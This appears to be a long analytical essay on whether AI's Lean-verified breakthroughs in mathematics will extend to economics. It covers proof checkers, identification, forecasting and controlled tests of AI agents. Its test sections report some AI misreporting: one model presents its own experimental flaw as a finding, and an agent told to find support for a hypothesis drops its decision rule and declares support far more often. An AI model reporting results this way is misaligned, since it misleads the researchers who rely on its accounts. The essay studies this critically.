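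The usual protection against a bug in one checker is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share the bug. Over the summer and autumn, Breitner added a stronger protection by supervising Claude as it wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem.

Even this is not an absolute guarantee. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that proof assumes that ordinary set theory contains no contradictions. The software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could also have a bug. To reduce that last risk, Breitner used AI to produce a second version, con-ron, in the programming language Rust. De Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' software.

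### Certifying the Riemann proof

The new checkers were barely finished when Alpöge released his proof on 20 November. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The joint statement follows four tests Buzzard set out on his blog just over a week earlier.

The first question was whether the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It helped that the problem was so famous. The statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version 16 months before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit one. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. It matches the usual wording and excludes the zeros that mathematicians already understand (−2, −4, −6 and so on), as well as *s* = 1, where the zeta function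 has no value but Lean requires a placeholder.

The second test was whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, his machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores. Alpöge's code is even longer, but within a day dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same file.

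The third test was whether the code proves Mathlib's statement or only something that looks like it. Volunteers put the official statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. These checks mean nobody has to read the whole proof to know what it proves. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain the entire claim and the other 175,185 support it.

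The last test was whether the proof itself is valid. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other programmers all accepted it. Con-leche took three and a quarter minutes on a large machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Sutherland works, and another checker, nanoda, took 28. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at first gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Sutherland ran the checks with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and an Anthropic model had also helped write the proof. This overlap is a minor concern because the verdicts came from fixed programs whose code is public, and many other people took part in the verification.

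A 76,000-line version of the proof, less than half a percent of the original length, appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed both versions. The theorem was already certain by then, but a team of mathematicians could realistically study the shorter version.

### Automatic formalisation

Until recently, the difficulty with Lean was translating proofs into it. Formalising a proof by hand is slow and tedious, and requires considerable mathematical expertise. In automatic formalisation, an AI model does the translation, but as late as May 2026 the results were poor. According to Quanta Magazine, a paper in which Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks was full of errors.

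In early September, Anthropic announced that a large team of agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. On 9 November it said it could now do the same job in 30 hours, about a ninth of the time. The cost may have fallen less, since it also depends on how many agents work at once.

The next day, a formal check confirmed Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott, of France's National Center for Scientific Research, first claimed to have proved this in 2013, but that version had problems. He believed he had fixed them, but the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages and had long been hard to check by hand.

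Checking a formal proof always took little work compared with writing one, and AI now makes the writing easy too. Taylor gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper. The kernel also helps the AI do the mathematics, because when the kernel rejects a step, the AI can try another and resubmit the proof as many times as necessary without waiting for a person. Economists have no comparable program to accept or reject an estimate of a policy's effects.

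After automatic formalisation, people still have to check what the formal statements mean, which can be a lot of work. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena reports that Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because a random mistake in a definition would probably make such an intricate theorem false and therefore unprovable. But some mistakes make a theorem easier to prove, as the faulty definition of a prime did, so a successful proof can't entirely replace a human reading of the definitions.

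### Correctness and understanding

Mathematicians want to know that a theorem is true and to understand why. Euclid's short proof that there are infinitely many primes shows both. Lean's kernel checks only that a proof is correct, so it can accept one that no person has followed.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, think this limits the value of many machine-made proofs. All seven are experts in formalisation and generally optimistic about AI. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem before Anthropic formalised it, so they think the 13 million lines are impressive but probably have little lasting use. Buzzard is continuing his own formalisation of a more modern proof. In February another company, Math, Inc., used AI to formalise a theorem on packing spheres while a team of mathematicians was still formalising it. The team tried to tidy up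 the company's code, decided it wasn't worth the effort, and wrote its own version with plenty of help from AI.

Nobody knew whether the claimed Navier–Stokes solution was right until the Lean proof left little doubt that it was. The written version is still mostly incomprehensible. Avigad and colleagues found astonishing and important mathematics in the October release, but they also found that most of the papers were impenetrable and that many of the written results differed from their formal versions in subtle or significant ways.

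They want more than correctness for largely practical reasons. Mathematicians who understand a proof can generalise it, connect it to other subjects or find unexpected uses for it. They also expect AI models to do better mathematics with a well-organised formal library. They fear that if companies spend millions of dollars on code that nobody uses, the effort could discourage good research and set the field back by decades.

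They don't think AI's proofs have to be obscure. They praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and an earlier result by Anthropic on the zeros of the zeta function, because both helped mathematicians understand the subject and others have since built on them. The October results may still do the same. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has promised to write its future papers more clearly and to pay for workshops and conferences where people can work out what the major AI results mean.

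## Whether success in mathematics carries over to economics

The argument that economics will follow mathematics has three premises: that AI solves hard problems in mathematics, that it can do so because mathematicians state their problems exactly and can check the answers easily, and that economics is enough like mathematics in both respects. People who think economists are safer, such as the Bloomberg writers, deny the third.

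AI's success in mathematics is no longer in doubt. djbinder calls the best systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Etingof and Gerovitch wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), the day before the October release, that language models could produce a decent result within an hour with little or no help from a mathematician. They also argue that AI will not make mathematicians obsolete, so even in mathematics, AI's ability to solve problems does not by itself show that it will replace people.

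It is less clear that exact problems and easy checking explain the success. Easy checking certainly helps, because a company can give a model huge numbers of problems during training and reward the right answers automatically. Later, an agent can keep trying until its answer passes. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a talk at a Californian town hall on AI and work, Wu (2026) argued more generally that a task's exposure to automation depends on whether people can measure the result and feed it back, not on whether the task is routine. By that test, proving a difficult theorem is more exposed than giving advice that looks easy.

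But easy checking can't fully explain AI's success in mathematics. Fewer than half of the October results had a complete Lean proof four days after OpenAI published them, so the agent may have found many of the others without checking them in Lean. AI models also write competent prose, which no program can certify. So economists can't conclude that they are safe just because their answers are hard to check. The argument supports a weaker conclusion, that AI will probably first master the parts of economics most like proof.

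In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie treats the difference between fields as a matter of degree. He ranks mathematics among the most codifiable fields, roughly those whose work can be spelled out as explicit steps. In his model, AI first makes research teams larger because each project costs less, then makes them smaller as it takes over members' tasks. Other things being equal, teams start to shrink sooner in fields where less of the work has to be human. Economics includes both codifiable work and work that has to be human, so a single answer for the whole profession makes little sense.

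### Production, verification and judgement

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) divides knowledge work into three parts, of which verification matters most for what an economist can safely hand over to AI. In *New tools for research in the age of AI*, a talk at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), he advised economists to delegate most where they can check the result easily, and to work alongside the AI where they can't. He calls the backlog of unchecked work "verification debt", which builds up faster the more an economist delegates. A human assistant who wants a letter of recommendation has a reason to be careful, but economists have no comparable way to motivate an AI agent, so they have to monitor it.

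Gans makes a similar division with the example of a letter. Before ChatGPT can write one, somebody has to decide whom to write to and why. Afterwards, somebody has to decide to send it and take responsibility for it. He calls these two tasks the bookends. For the October release, mathematicians had already done the first by posing the problems, and Lean did part of the second. Economists usually have to do both themselves.

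The same division looks different in each of the four kinds of economic work.

| Kind of work | Production | Verification | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | Deriving a result from assumptions | A computer can check the proof | Choosing assumptions that fit the situation |
| Empirical economics | Cleaning data, writing code, estimating | Others can rerun the code, but identification needs an argument | Choosing the question and the comparison |
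| Policy advice | Gathering facts, drafting the memo | Staff can check the facts, but rarely the predicted effects | Knowing what the decision-maker needs |
| Forecasting | Calculating the forecast | Events give a verdict, often slowly | Deciding when to distrust the model |

AI can already do much of the production in all four, but verification varies far more. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts whether growth will rise or fall 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. To have an 80% chance of recognising this skill, while keeping the risk of mistaking luck for skill to one in twenty, we would need about 150 forecasts. At one forecast a quarter, that would take about 38 years, whereas a computer can check the Riemann proof in minutes. An AI could build up a record faster by forecasting hundreds of series at once, but one pandemic would upset most of them together, so they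 would not be hundreds of independent tests.

Policy advice is also difficult because there may be no agreed standard for recognising a complete answer. Sahm's team had none for its memos on the $400 question, although it could check every figure in them.

### A theorem about auctions

In a second-price auction, each bidder hands in one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. *Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook, explains that bidding exactly what the object is worth to you is a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid can give you a better result, whatever the other bidders do.

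The proof has two cases. Suppose a painting is worth $40 to a bidder. Only the highest rival bid matters, because it determines both whether she wins and what she pays.

- **The highest rival bid is below $40, say $30.** A bid of $40 wins, and she gains $10. Any other bid above $30 also wins at the same price, so it gains the same $10. A bid below $30 loses and gains nothing.
- **The highest rival bid is above $40, say $45.** A bid of $40 loses and costs her nothing. Any other bid below $45 also loses. A bid above $45 wins, but she pays $45 for something worth $40 to her and is $5 worse off.

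If the highest rival bid is exactly $40, she gains nothing whether she wins or loses. So no other bid ever does better than $40, and the same reasoning works for any other value. She doesn't need to know how many rivals she has or how they will bid.

An AI can produce a proof like this, and Lean can check it. The start-up Axiom Math has begun EconLib, a project to formalise economic theory, with a harder result, Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem. The theorem concerns two people who start from the same beliefs and then see different evidence. If their resulting estimates are common knowledge (each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the estimates must be equal. Fortune reported that Axiom's system had flagged an assumption that Aumann stated but never proved. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, asked his colleagues about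 the assumption and found that they had thought Aumann had dealt with it. Axiom Math's online code collection, *Agree to Disagree*, includes the system's own proofs and a version that people tidied up by hand.

Brian Albrecht, an economist who uses Lean in his work on competition law and has no connection with Axiom, called this an "exciting time for economic theory", according to ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on AI, EconLib, and the Future of Economic Theory*. Economic theory looks enough like mathematics for success in producing and verifying theorems to carry over.

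### How people bid

The auction proof assumes that bidders know what the object is worth to them, care only about their own profit and trust the seller to follow the rules. It shows what such bidders should do, but economists have to observe real people to find out how they behave.

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran second-price auctions for money with business and economics students at the University of Houston. They gave each student a random value between $0 and $28.30 in every round, so they knew exactly what each student should bid, and most bid too much. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) found a different pattern in another experiment.

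| Experiment | Bids above value | Bids equal to value | Bids below value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagel and Levin, 5 bidders | 67.2% | 27.0% | 5.7% |
| Kagel and Levin, 10 bidders | 57.9% | 32.5% | 9.6% |
| *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* | 39% | 18% | 42% |

Kagel and Levin counted any bid within five cents of the value as equal to it, whereas the 18% in the later experiment counts only exact matches. That share rises to 28% if bids within one token, the experiment's currency, are included. Under either definition, most bids in both experiments missed the value. The direction of the mistake differed between the experiments, and the theorem does not help predict it.

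Kagel and Levin attribute the overbidding partly to how seldom it lost students money. With five bidders, the winner lost money only about a quarter of the time, and the others lost nothing. Few students learned from experience, and only two of the 21 finished by bidding their exact value for five or more rounds in a row.

The students did much better in earlier experiments with ascending auctions, where the price climbs until one bidder is left. In theory the two formats call for the same strategy. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) explains why people find the ascending format easier. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction has to compare strategies case by case, as in the proof, while a bidder in an ascending auction only has to stay in until the price reaches the object's value. Theorists have since defined this difference exactly and proved theorems about it. Under standard theory, they had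 little reason to look for it until experiments showed people behaving differently in auctions that were supposed to be equivalent.

Laboratory results still surprise theorists. *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (Ke, Kubitz and Liu, 2026) studies auctions in which bidders must spend money to find out what an asset is worth. A seller can shortlist interested bidders at random, or ask for non-binding first bids and shortlist the highest bidders. With high entry costs, the model predicted the same average revenue from both methods. In the laboratory, asking for first bids raised more, mainly because more people took part than the model predicted. People also overbid on average in the final second-price auction.

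The theory is still useful. When Kagel and Levin changed the rule so that winners paid their own bid, about nine in ten bids fell below value, and when winners paid the third-highest bid, most bids rose above value. The theory predicted both shifts, though it was poor at predicting exactly what people would bid. Even if an AI proved a hundred new auction theorems, a government would still have to work out which one fits the bidders for its oil leases.

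### Correct code and a wrong estimate

In empirical economics, a correct calculation can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a government training program raises unemployed people's later pay by $1,000 a year, while each year out of work lowers it by $2,000. The people who took the training had been out of work for two years on average, and those who didn't for half a year. If the groups are otherwise alike, the trained group will earn $2,000 a year less on average, and someone comparing the two averages could wrongly conclude that the training lowered pay.

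If pay would otherwise average $30,000, the untrained group earns $29,000 and the trained group $27,000. An analyst who compares the two groups will conclude that training lowers pay by $2,000. Both the sign and the size of this estimate are wrong, so the government might close a programme that works.

Economists call this omitted-variable bias. In its simplest form, pay depends on training *T*, time out of work *Z* and other influences *u* that have nothing to do with training:

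pay = α + β*T* + γ*Z* + *u*

Here α is the starting level of pay, β is the true effect of training, and γ is the effect of each year out of work. If the analyst leaves out *Z*, the expected estimate is

β + γδ

where δ is the average difference in *Z* between the trained and untrained groups. In the example, that is 1,000 + (−2,000 × 1.5) = −2,000. The bias disappears only if the omitted variable has no effect on pay (γ = 0) or is the same on average in both groups (δ = 0).

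Checking the code would not reveal the mistake. A second AI agent that made the same comparison in a different programming language would also get −$2,000. A million more records would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the mistake. If the records include time out of work, the analyst can add it to the calculation and recover the true $1,000. But the groups may also differ in something nobody recorded, such as motivation.

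Controlling for every available variable can also give the wrong answer. If the training works by helping people into better occupations, an analyst who compares only people in the same occupation would miss much of the effect the government wants to know about. To choose the right variables, the analyst needs to know how people came to take the course and how it changes their prospects.

This is why verification needs an identification argument. If the programme had too few places and the employment office drew names at random, δ would be zero on average for every omitted variable, including motivation. The analyst could then compare those who won a place with those who didn't. But somebody would have to establish that the draw was fair and that staff didn't let in applicants they liked. An AI can read the rules and look for signs of cheating in the data, but it may still be unable to tell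 whether staff followed the rules, because nobody recorded what they did.

In the lecture slides *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and Natural Language Processing*, Medeiros (2026) argues that AI expands what economists can measure, forecast and simulate, but does not replace identification, economic theory or careful validation. In mathematics, a person still has to confirm that a formal statement means what it should. That statement was only nine lines long for the October result on the zeta function, whereas in the training study a computer can't settle most of the argument.

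### Easy methods and repeated attempts

Some identification strategies are so common that an AI can apply them almost by recipe. In difference-in-differences, the most popular, an economist compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. If employment fell by 5% in restaurants after a new migration rule and by 2% in a similar industry that employed few migrants, the estimated effect is a fall of three percentage points. This is right only if employment in the two industries would have changed at the same rate without the rule, which nobody can observe.

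In *AI One-Shot Papers*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) looked at 592 papers from an automated system for evaluating policies. By the papers' own descriptions, 64.2% used difference-in-differences or a close relative, while only about 35% of the NBER's working papers in empirical microeconomics even mention the method. This worries him because it is the easiest method to run mechanically but takes a lot of care to do well. The comparison suggests that the system favours an easy method whose key assumption is hard to check, though it doesn't show that the AI-written papers are wrong.

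Another danger is that repeated attempts, which make AI so effective at proof, can make empirical research less reliable. A mathematician can let an agent try a thousand proofs because the kernel will reject the bad ones. Economists often use a much weaker filter, statistical significance. At the usual threshold, a test for an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of appearing to find it. Twenty such tests, if independent, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false finding, and a thousand would produce about 50.

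P-hacking is adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Research in the Time of AI*, found it extremely worrying that Claude Code tended to show him what percentage of his estimates were significant. But he expects easier replication to offset the problem, because anyone will be able to rerun old studies and find the suspicious ones. That would work best where researchers have published their data and code. Rerunning a study would not, however, expose an omitted variable that isn't in the data.

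### Forecasts that change the outcome

The Bloomberg writers base their main argument on forecasting. Unlike a theorem, an economic forecast can become true or false because of how people react to it. In 凤凰网's account, the writers imagine that AI becomes the world's best forecaster and predicts a recession. The central bank might then cut interest rates sharply and the government might spend more, preventing the recession. Or the forecast might cause the recession by making markets crash and consumers stop spending.

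Long before AI, economists studied whether a public forecast can be correct if people react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists under fairly mild conditions. The outcome has to stay within a fixed range, and people's reaction has to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

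Suppose next year's growth, in percent, will be

3 − 0.5 × forecast

because the central bank raises interest rates when it expects faster growth. If a forecaster publishes 3%, growth will be only 1.5%. If the forecaster publishes 1.5% instead, growth will be 2.25%. But a forecast of 2% comes true, because 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. The forecaster has to allow for the reaction before publishing.

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose growth can't fall below −10% or rise above 10%. Growth will then be at least as high as a forecast of −10% and no higher than a forecast of 10%. So as the forecast rises from −10% to 10%, the outcome minus the forecast starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. If this difference never jumps, it must equal zero at some forecast, and that forecast is correct.

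So public forecasts need not defeat themselves, contrary to the Bloomberg argument, but they can when reactions to them are abrupt. Suppose a parliament passes an emergency package whenever the official forecast is below zero, and that growth will be 2% with the package and −1% without it. Any forecast below zero leads to growth of 2%, and any other forecast leads to −1%, so every forecast is wrong. Reactions across a whole economy are probably smoother, because millions of households and firms don't all change their plans at the same forecast level.

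Even when a correct forecast exists, it may be hard to find. In the first example, a forecaster who publishes the latest outcome each time goes from 3 to 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875, approaching 2. If the reaction is stronger, say 6 − 2 × forecast, the correct forecast is still 2, but the same method goes from 3 to 0, then 6, then −6. The forecaster has to know the strength of the reaction in advance. Estimating it from past data is another identification problem, because forecasts and growth also move together for other reasons.

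There can also be more than one correct forecast. If a respected forecaster predicts that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the forecaster predicts that the bank will survive, customers may leave their money there. Either forecast would come true, so the forecaster can't choose which to publish on accuracy alone. The choice requires judgement about consequences, and people may not want to leave it to an AI even if its forecasts are excellent.

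All these difficulties apply to human forecasters too. They help explain why forecasting is harder than proving theorems, but they give no reason to expect people to forecast better than AI. They also matter much less for the many forecasts that hardly anyone reacts to, such as a consultancy's private note to a client about steel prices.

### When a new policy changes behaviour

Robert Lucas described a related problem, which economists call the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). A statistical relationship that held under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt their behaviour to the new policy.

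Take a simple economy in which the unemployment rate is

5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For decades, inflation has averaged 2%, and people expect 2%. Unemployment was 5% in years when inflation was 2%, and 4% in years when inflation happened to reach 4%. An economist could correctly conclude from the data that each extra point of inflation had gone with half a point less unemployment.

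A government reads this and decides to keep inflation at 4% permanently, hoping for 4% unemployment. It may succeed at first, but once people expect 4% inflation, the term in brackets is zero and unemployment returns to 5%. The country has more inflation and no lasting gain in jobs, even though the data were accurate and the code was correct.

More data from the old period would not have helped, because it contains no years in which people expected 4%. This matters for any AI that learns mainly from past patterns, though it could do better by modelling how people form expectations or by studying other countries that made a similar change. Both approaches still require economic theory and a judgment about which assumptions fit. Lucas aimed his critique at models that people had built, and economists still disagree about how to answer it, so AI would not start at a disadvantage.

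### Routine work and imperfect checks

Much of what economists do is less demanding than these examples. An economist can easily check whether a program reproduces the numbers in a published table, or whether a memo on the latest jobs figures matches the official release, and the answer is a clear yes or no. For work like this, the comparison with mathematics is reasonably close.

Economists have already used AI to replicate and extend published studies. Stanford (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist at the university, showed an audience how AI had replicated in 45 minutes his 2020 paper on voting by mail. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) presents a system that goes beyond replication. In his NBER talk, Goldsmith-Pinkham used AI to rebuild a 2017 study of mortgages with newer data and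 add new analysis in about three hours. He said this was easy because the AI was following existing work, and that coming up with new ideas and questions is much harder.

AI can also do some of the checking. The start-up Refine.ink sells a tool that looks for mistakes in a paper's mathematics and empirical strategy (Princeton 2025). A good tool might well flag the possibility that the people in the training study had been out of work for longer than the rest. AI can therefore criticize identification too, although raising an objection is easier than settling it.

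How much a second AI helps in checking for errors depends on how independent it is of the first. If two agents each miss 20% of serious errors independently, together they will miss only 4%. If they have learned the same habits and miss the same errors, together they will still miss 20%. Lean users reduce this risk by running proof checkers written by different people. Economists can use models from different companies, but these have learned from much the same published research and may share its blind spots.

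In March, Goldsmith-Pinkham wrote that AI could replace execution skills such as coding and drafting, but not, "at least not yet", the ability to choose an important question, recognise a credible research design or know where the data are misleading. He was writing before AI solved most of the year's famous problems in mathematics. His list is a good guide to what makes empirical economics hard, but weaker evidence about what AI will be unable to do in a year.

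If producing research keeps getting cheaper, economists may spend more of their time on verification. *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* already lists standard identification strategies among the tasks that AI can largely do, and predicts that the difficulty will shift to deciding which claims to believe. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach a similar conclusion for the whole economy, using a theoretical model in which the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it. Even if both predictions are right, humans may not keep doing the checking. Gans thinks AI could become quite reliable at checking work on many problems, and that the hard part will be finding out where it is unreliable.

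Economists have never had a perfect check on their own work either. Edward Leamer's 1983 paper "Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics" was one of several at the time that criticized economists for doing a poor job of finding out what causes what, as *AI Revolution, Meet the Credibility Revolution* recounts. Governments and companies still employed economists because imperfect advice was more useful than none. They could accept imperfect advice from an AI for the same reason, particularly if it made no more mistakes than their staff and cost far less.

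## Controlled tests of AI on economic research

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI does economists' work. Some grade it against an employer's standard or compare it with human teams, and others give many AI agents the same data and measure how much their answers differ. AI companies release models faster than researchers can test them, so the age of the tested models matters almost as much as their scores.

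### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI researchers gave six models, including the newest, tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which Epoch published on 17 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

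Epoch studies AI, but its staff do much of what a policy economist does. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of tests in October, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each. If the tasks and grading changed little between the rounds, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in under four weeks, while OpenAI's stayed the same.

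Each score is the share of items on a grading list that the work satisfied, so a model can average 82% and still miss at least one item on every task. If a short report has 20 requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. To produce a flawless report half the time, it would need about a 97% chance on each item. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same reports, so flawless reports are more common than this. An employer would still have to check every item, because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong.

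In the November research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which makes it risky to let a model decide whether its own report is ready. The best result was in data-centre research, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not that of an employee.

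In October, GPT-6 Astra mistook a flaw in its own experiment for a result, an error that would worry empirical economists. It was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The code ran and the percentage was presumably right, but Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. An economist would make the same mistake by mailing a survey to the wrong addresses and counting the missing replies as refusals.

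### Reproducing published studies

The Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to redo published studies, helped run a trial that compared AI with people, rather than with a standard as Epoch had done. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that the organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams of three types. Some teams worked without AI and some used it as an assistant. In the AI-led teams, people guided the AI as little as possible while it did the checking. All the teams tried to reproduce numerical results from published social science articles.

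Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* that AI working alone succeeded 37% of the time. In the 2025 abstract, human teams outperformed AI-led teams by 57 percentage points, so people would have succeeded about 94% of the time if the gap stayed the same in the final version. Teams with an AI assistant did about as well as people alone.

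AI assistance seems to have made people worse at finding mistakes. In the working paper from the same trial, Brodeur and colleagues report that human-only teams found significantly more major errors than AI-assisted teams, which found 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams. People may be less inclined to read the code closely when an assistant quickly reproduces the published number, but the trial did not test that explanation.

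The final paper, published in June 2026, concludes that expert human judgement "currently remains indispensable" for reliable checking. But the working paper dates from January 2025, so the teams must have used models from 2024 or earlier, before coding agents came into wide use. The trial is good evidence about those older models, and its random assignment makes it the most careful comparison with people, but it doesn't show whether a team with a current agent would still miss more errors.

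Newer agents do much better at the mechanical part. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT 5.5) to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy. When the agents had the original code, they reproduced everything except one significance marker, which was a misprint in the published table.

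Without the code, Claude Code exactly matched the published figures for fewer than 1% of the coefficients on average. Codex did so for 1.1% when it had only a description of the methods, but for 39% when it had the exact model and information about the results. Both agents were better at getting the direction and statistical significance right. From the description of the methods alone, Claude Code got both right for 69% of the coefficients, and Codex for 78%. When the agents were also given the exact model, both rates exceeded 91%.

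Most of the remaining differences came from choices that were not explained in the article. In one survey, for example, the value 999,996 in the income column means the person gave no answer. A researcher has to decide whether to drop these people or estimate their incomes, and either choice changes the sample. The original code records the decision but the article does not, so a careful human without the code would have had to guess too.

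### Many agents, one dataset

Reproducing a paper means matching a known result, but most empirical economists are looking for an answer that nobody has yet. When several teams look for it in the same data, they often disagree. In one finance study, 164 teams tested the same six hypotheses about market quality, and the variation in estimates between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a typical analysis. Researchers call this variation "nonstandard error". The study took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined working time.

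In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the exercise with 150 Claude agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. The agents analysed a decade of trading in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. The dataset had about seven billion rows, and the experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

The agents disagreed much as people do, usually for a reason an outsider can identify. When asked how trading volume had changed, agents that counted dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both are correct, because the fund's share price rose over the decade and traders exchanged fewer shares for more money. The middle half of the estimates from all 150 agents spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that made the same choice, it spanned no more than a quarter of a point. Running more agents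 won't settle whether trading has grown, because the answer depends on how trading is defined.

Some differences were harder to defend. Many agents judged the market's efficiency by measuring how strongly one price change predicts the next. Those that ignored whether the relationship was positive or negative typically found a rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign typically found a fall of 0.6%. A reader of the finished report might never notice this choice.

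The choice of measure also depended on the model. Every Opus agent tested efficiency with variance ratios, while 87% of Sonnet agents used autocorrelation. An economist who ran the same model ten times would see less disagreement than one who used several models, and might wrongly conclude that the answer was robust. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 Codex agents on the first stage. Their median estimate of the cost of trading, which has a clear definition, matched the Claude agents' to the first decimal place. To measure volume, 34 of the 35 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

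All 150 Claude agents estimated a straight-line trend. In the human study, 58% of teams had worked with relative changes, which no agent tried. The agents' instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have influenced their choice, but the result shows that a large group of agents can miss an approach that most human teams used.

Gao and Xiao then let the agents read AI-written reviews of their work. About 42% changed their measure, but the range of estimates hardly narrowed. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the estimates within some groups converged by 80% to 99%, mostly through imitation. Among agents measuring volume, 87% of those that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If either group had found a good reason to switch, the other should have kept its original measure.

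Alizadeh and colleagues ran a similar test on immigration and support for social policy, which 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. They ran each agent 20 times and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

| Group | Average number of estimates per run or team | Estimates that could not rule out zero effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 15.9 | 58.5% |
| Codex (GPT 5.5) | 17.9 | 60.8% |
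| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 52.9 | 76.8% |

On most outcomes, the agents' estimates were similar to the human teams'. Codex tried about as many approaches as people did and Claude Code about three times as many, which doesn't support the common fear that AI will push everyone towards a single method. The agents also didn't search for statistically significant results when nobody had asked them to. More than three-quarters of the estimates Claude Code reported were insignificant.

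### When the user wants a particular answer

Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%.

A careful analyst decides beforehand what will count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Under the new instruction, Claude Code omitted its rule rather than relaxing it, so it could present whichever estimates fitted. About a fifth of its estimates under the neutral prompt were negative and significant, or roughly ten in a typical run, enough to fill a table. Every number in such a table could be correct, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

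Merely giving the agents an opinion had less effect in this experiment. When the prompt described a researcher who opposed immigration, the agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates and conclusions stayed the same. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), by contrast, agents with different personas reached different and often opposing conclusions. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had analysed, they reproduced 72% of the gap between teams of different ideologies. The two experiments gave the agents their opinions in different ways. They may also have measured different things, since *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* compares the estimates that agents chose to report, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues pooled all the estimates that the agents ran. Agents with different personas could run the same analyses but report different ones.

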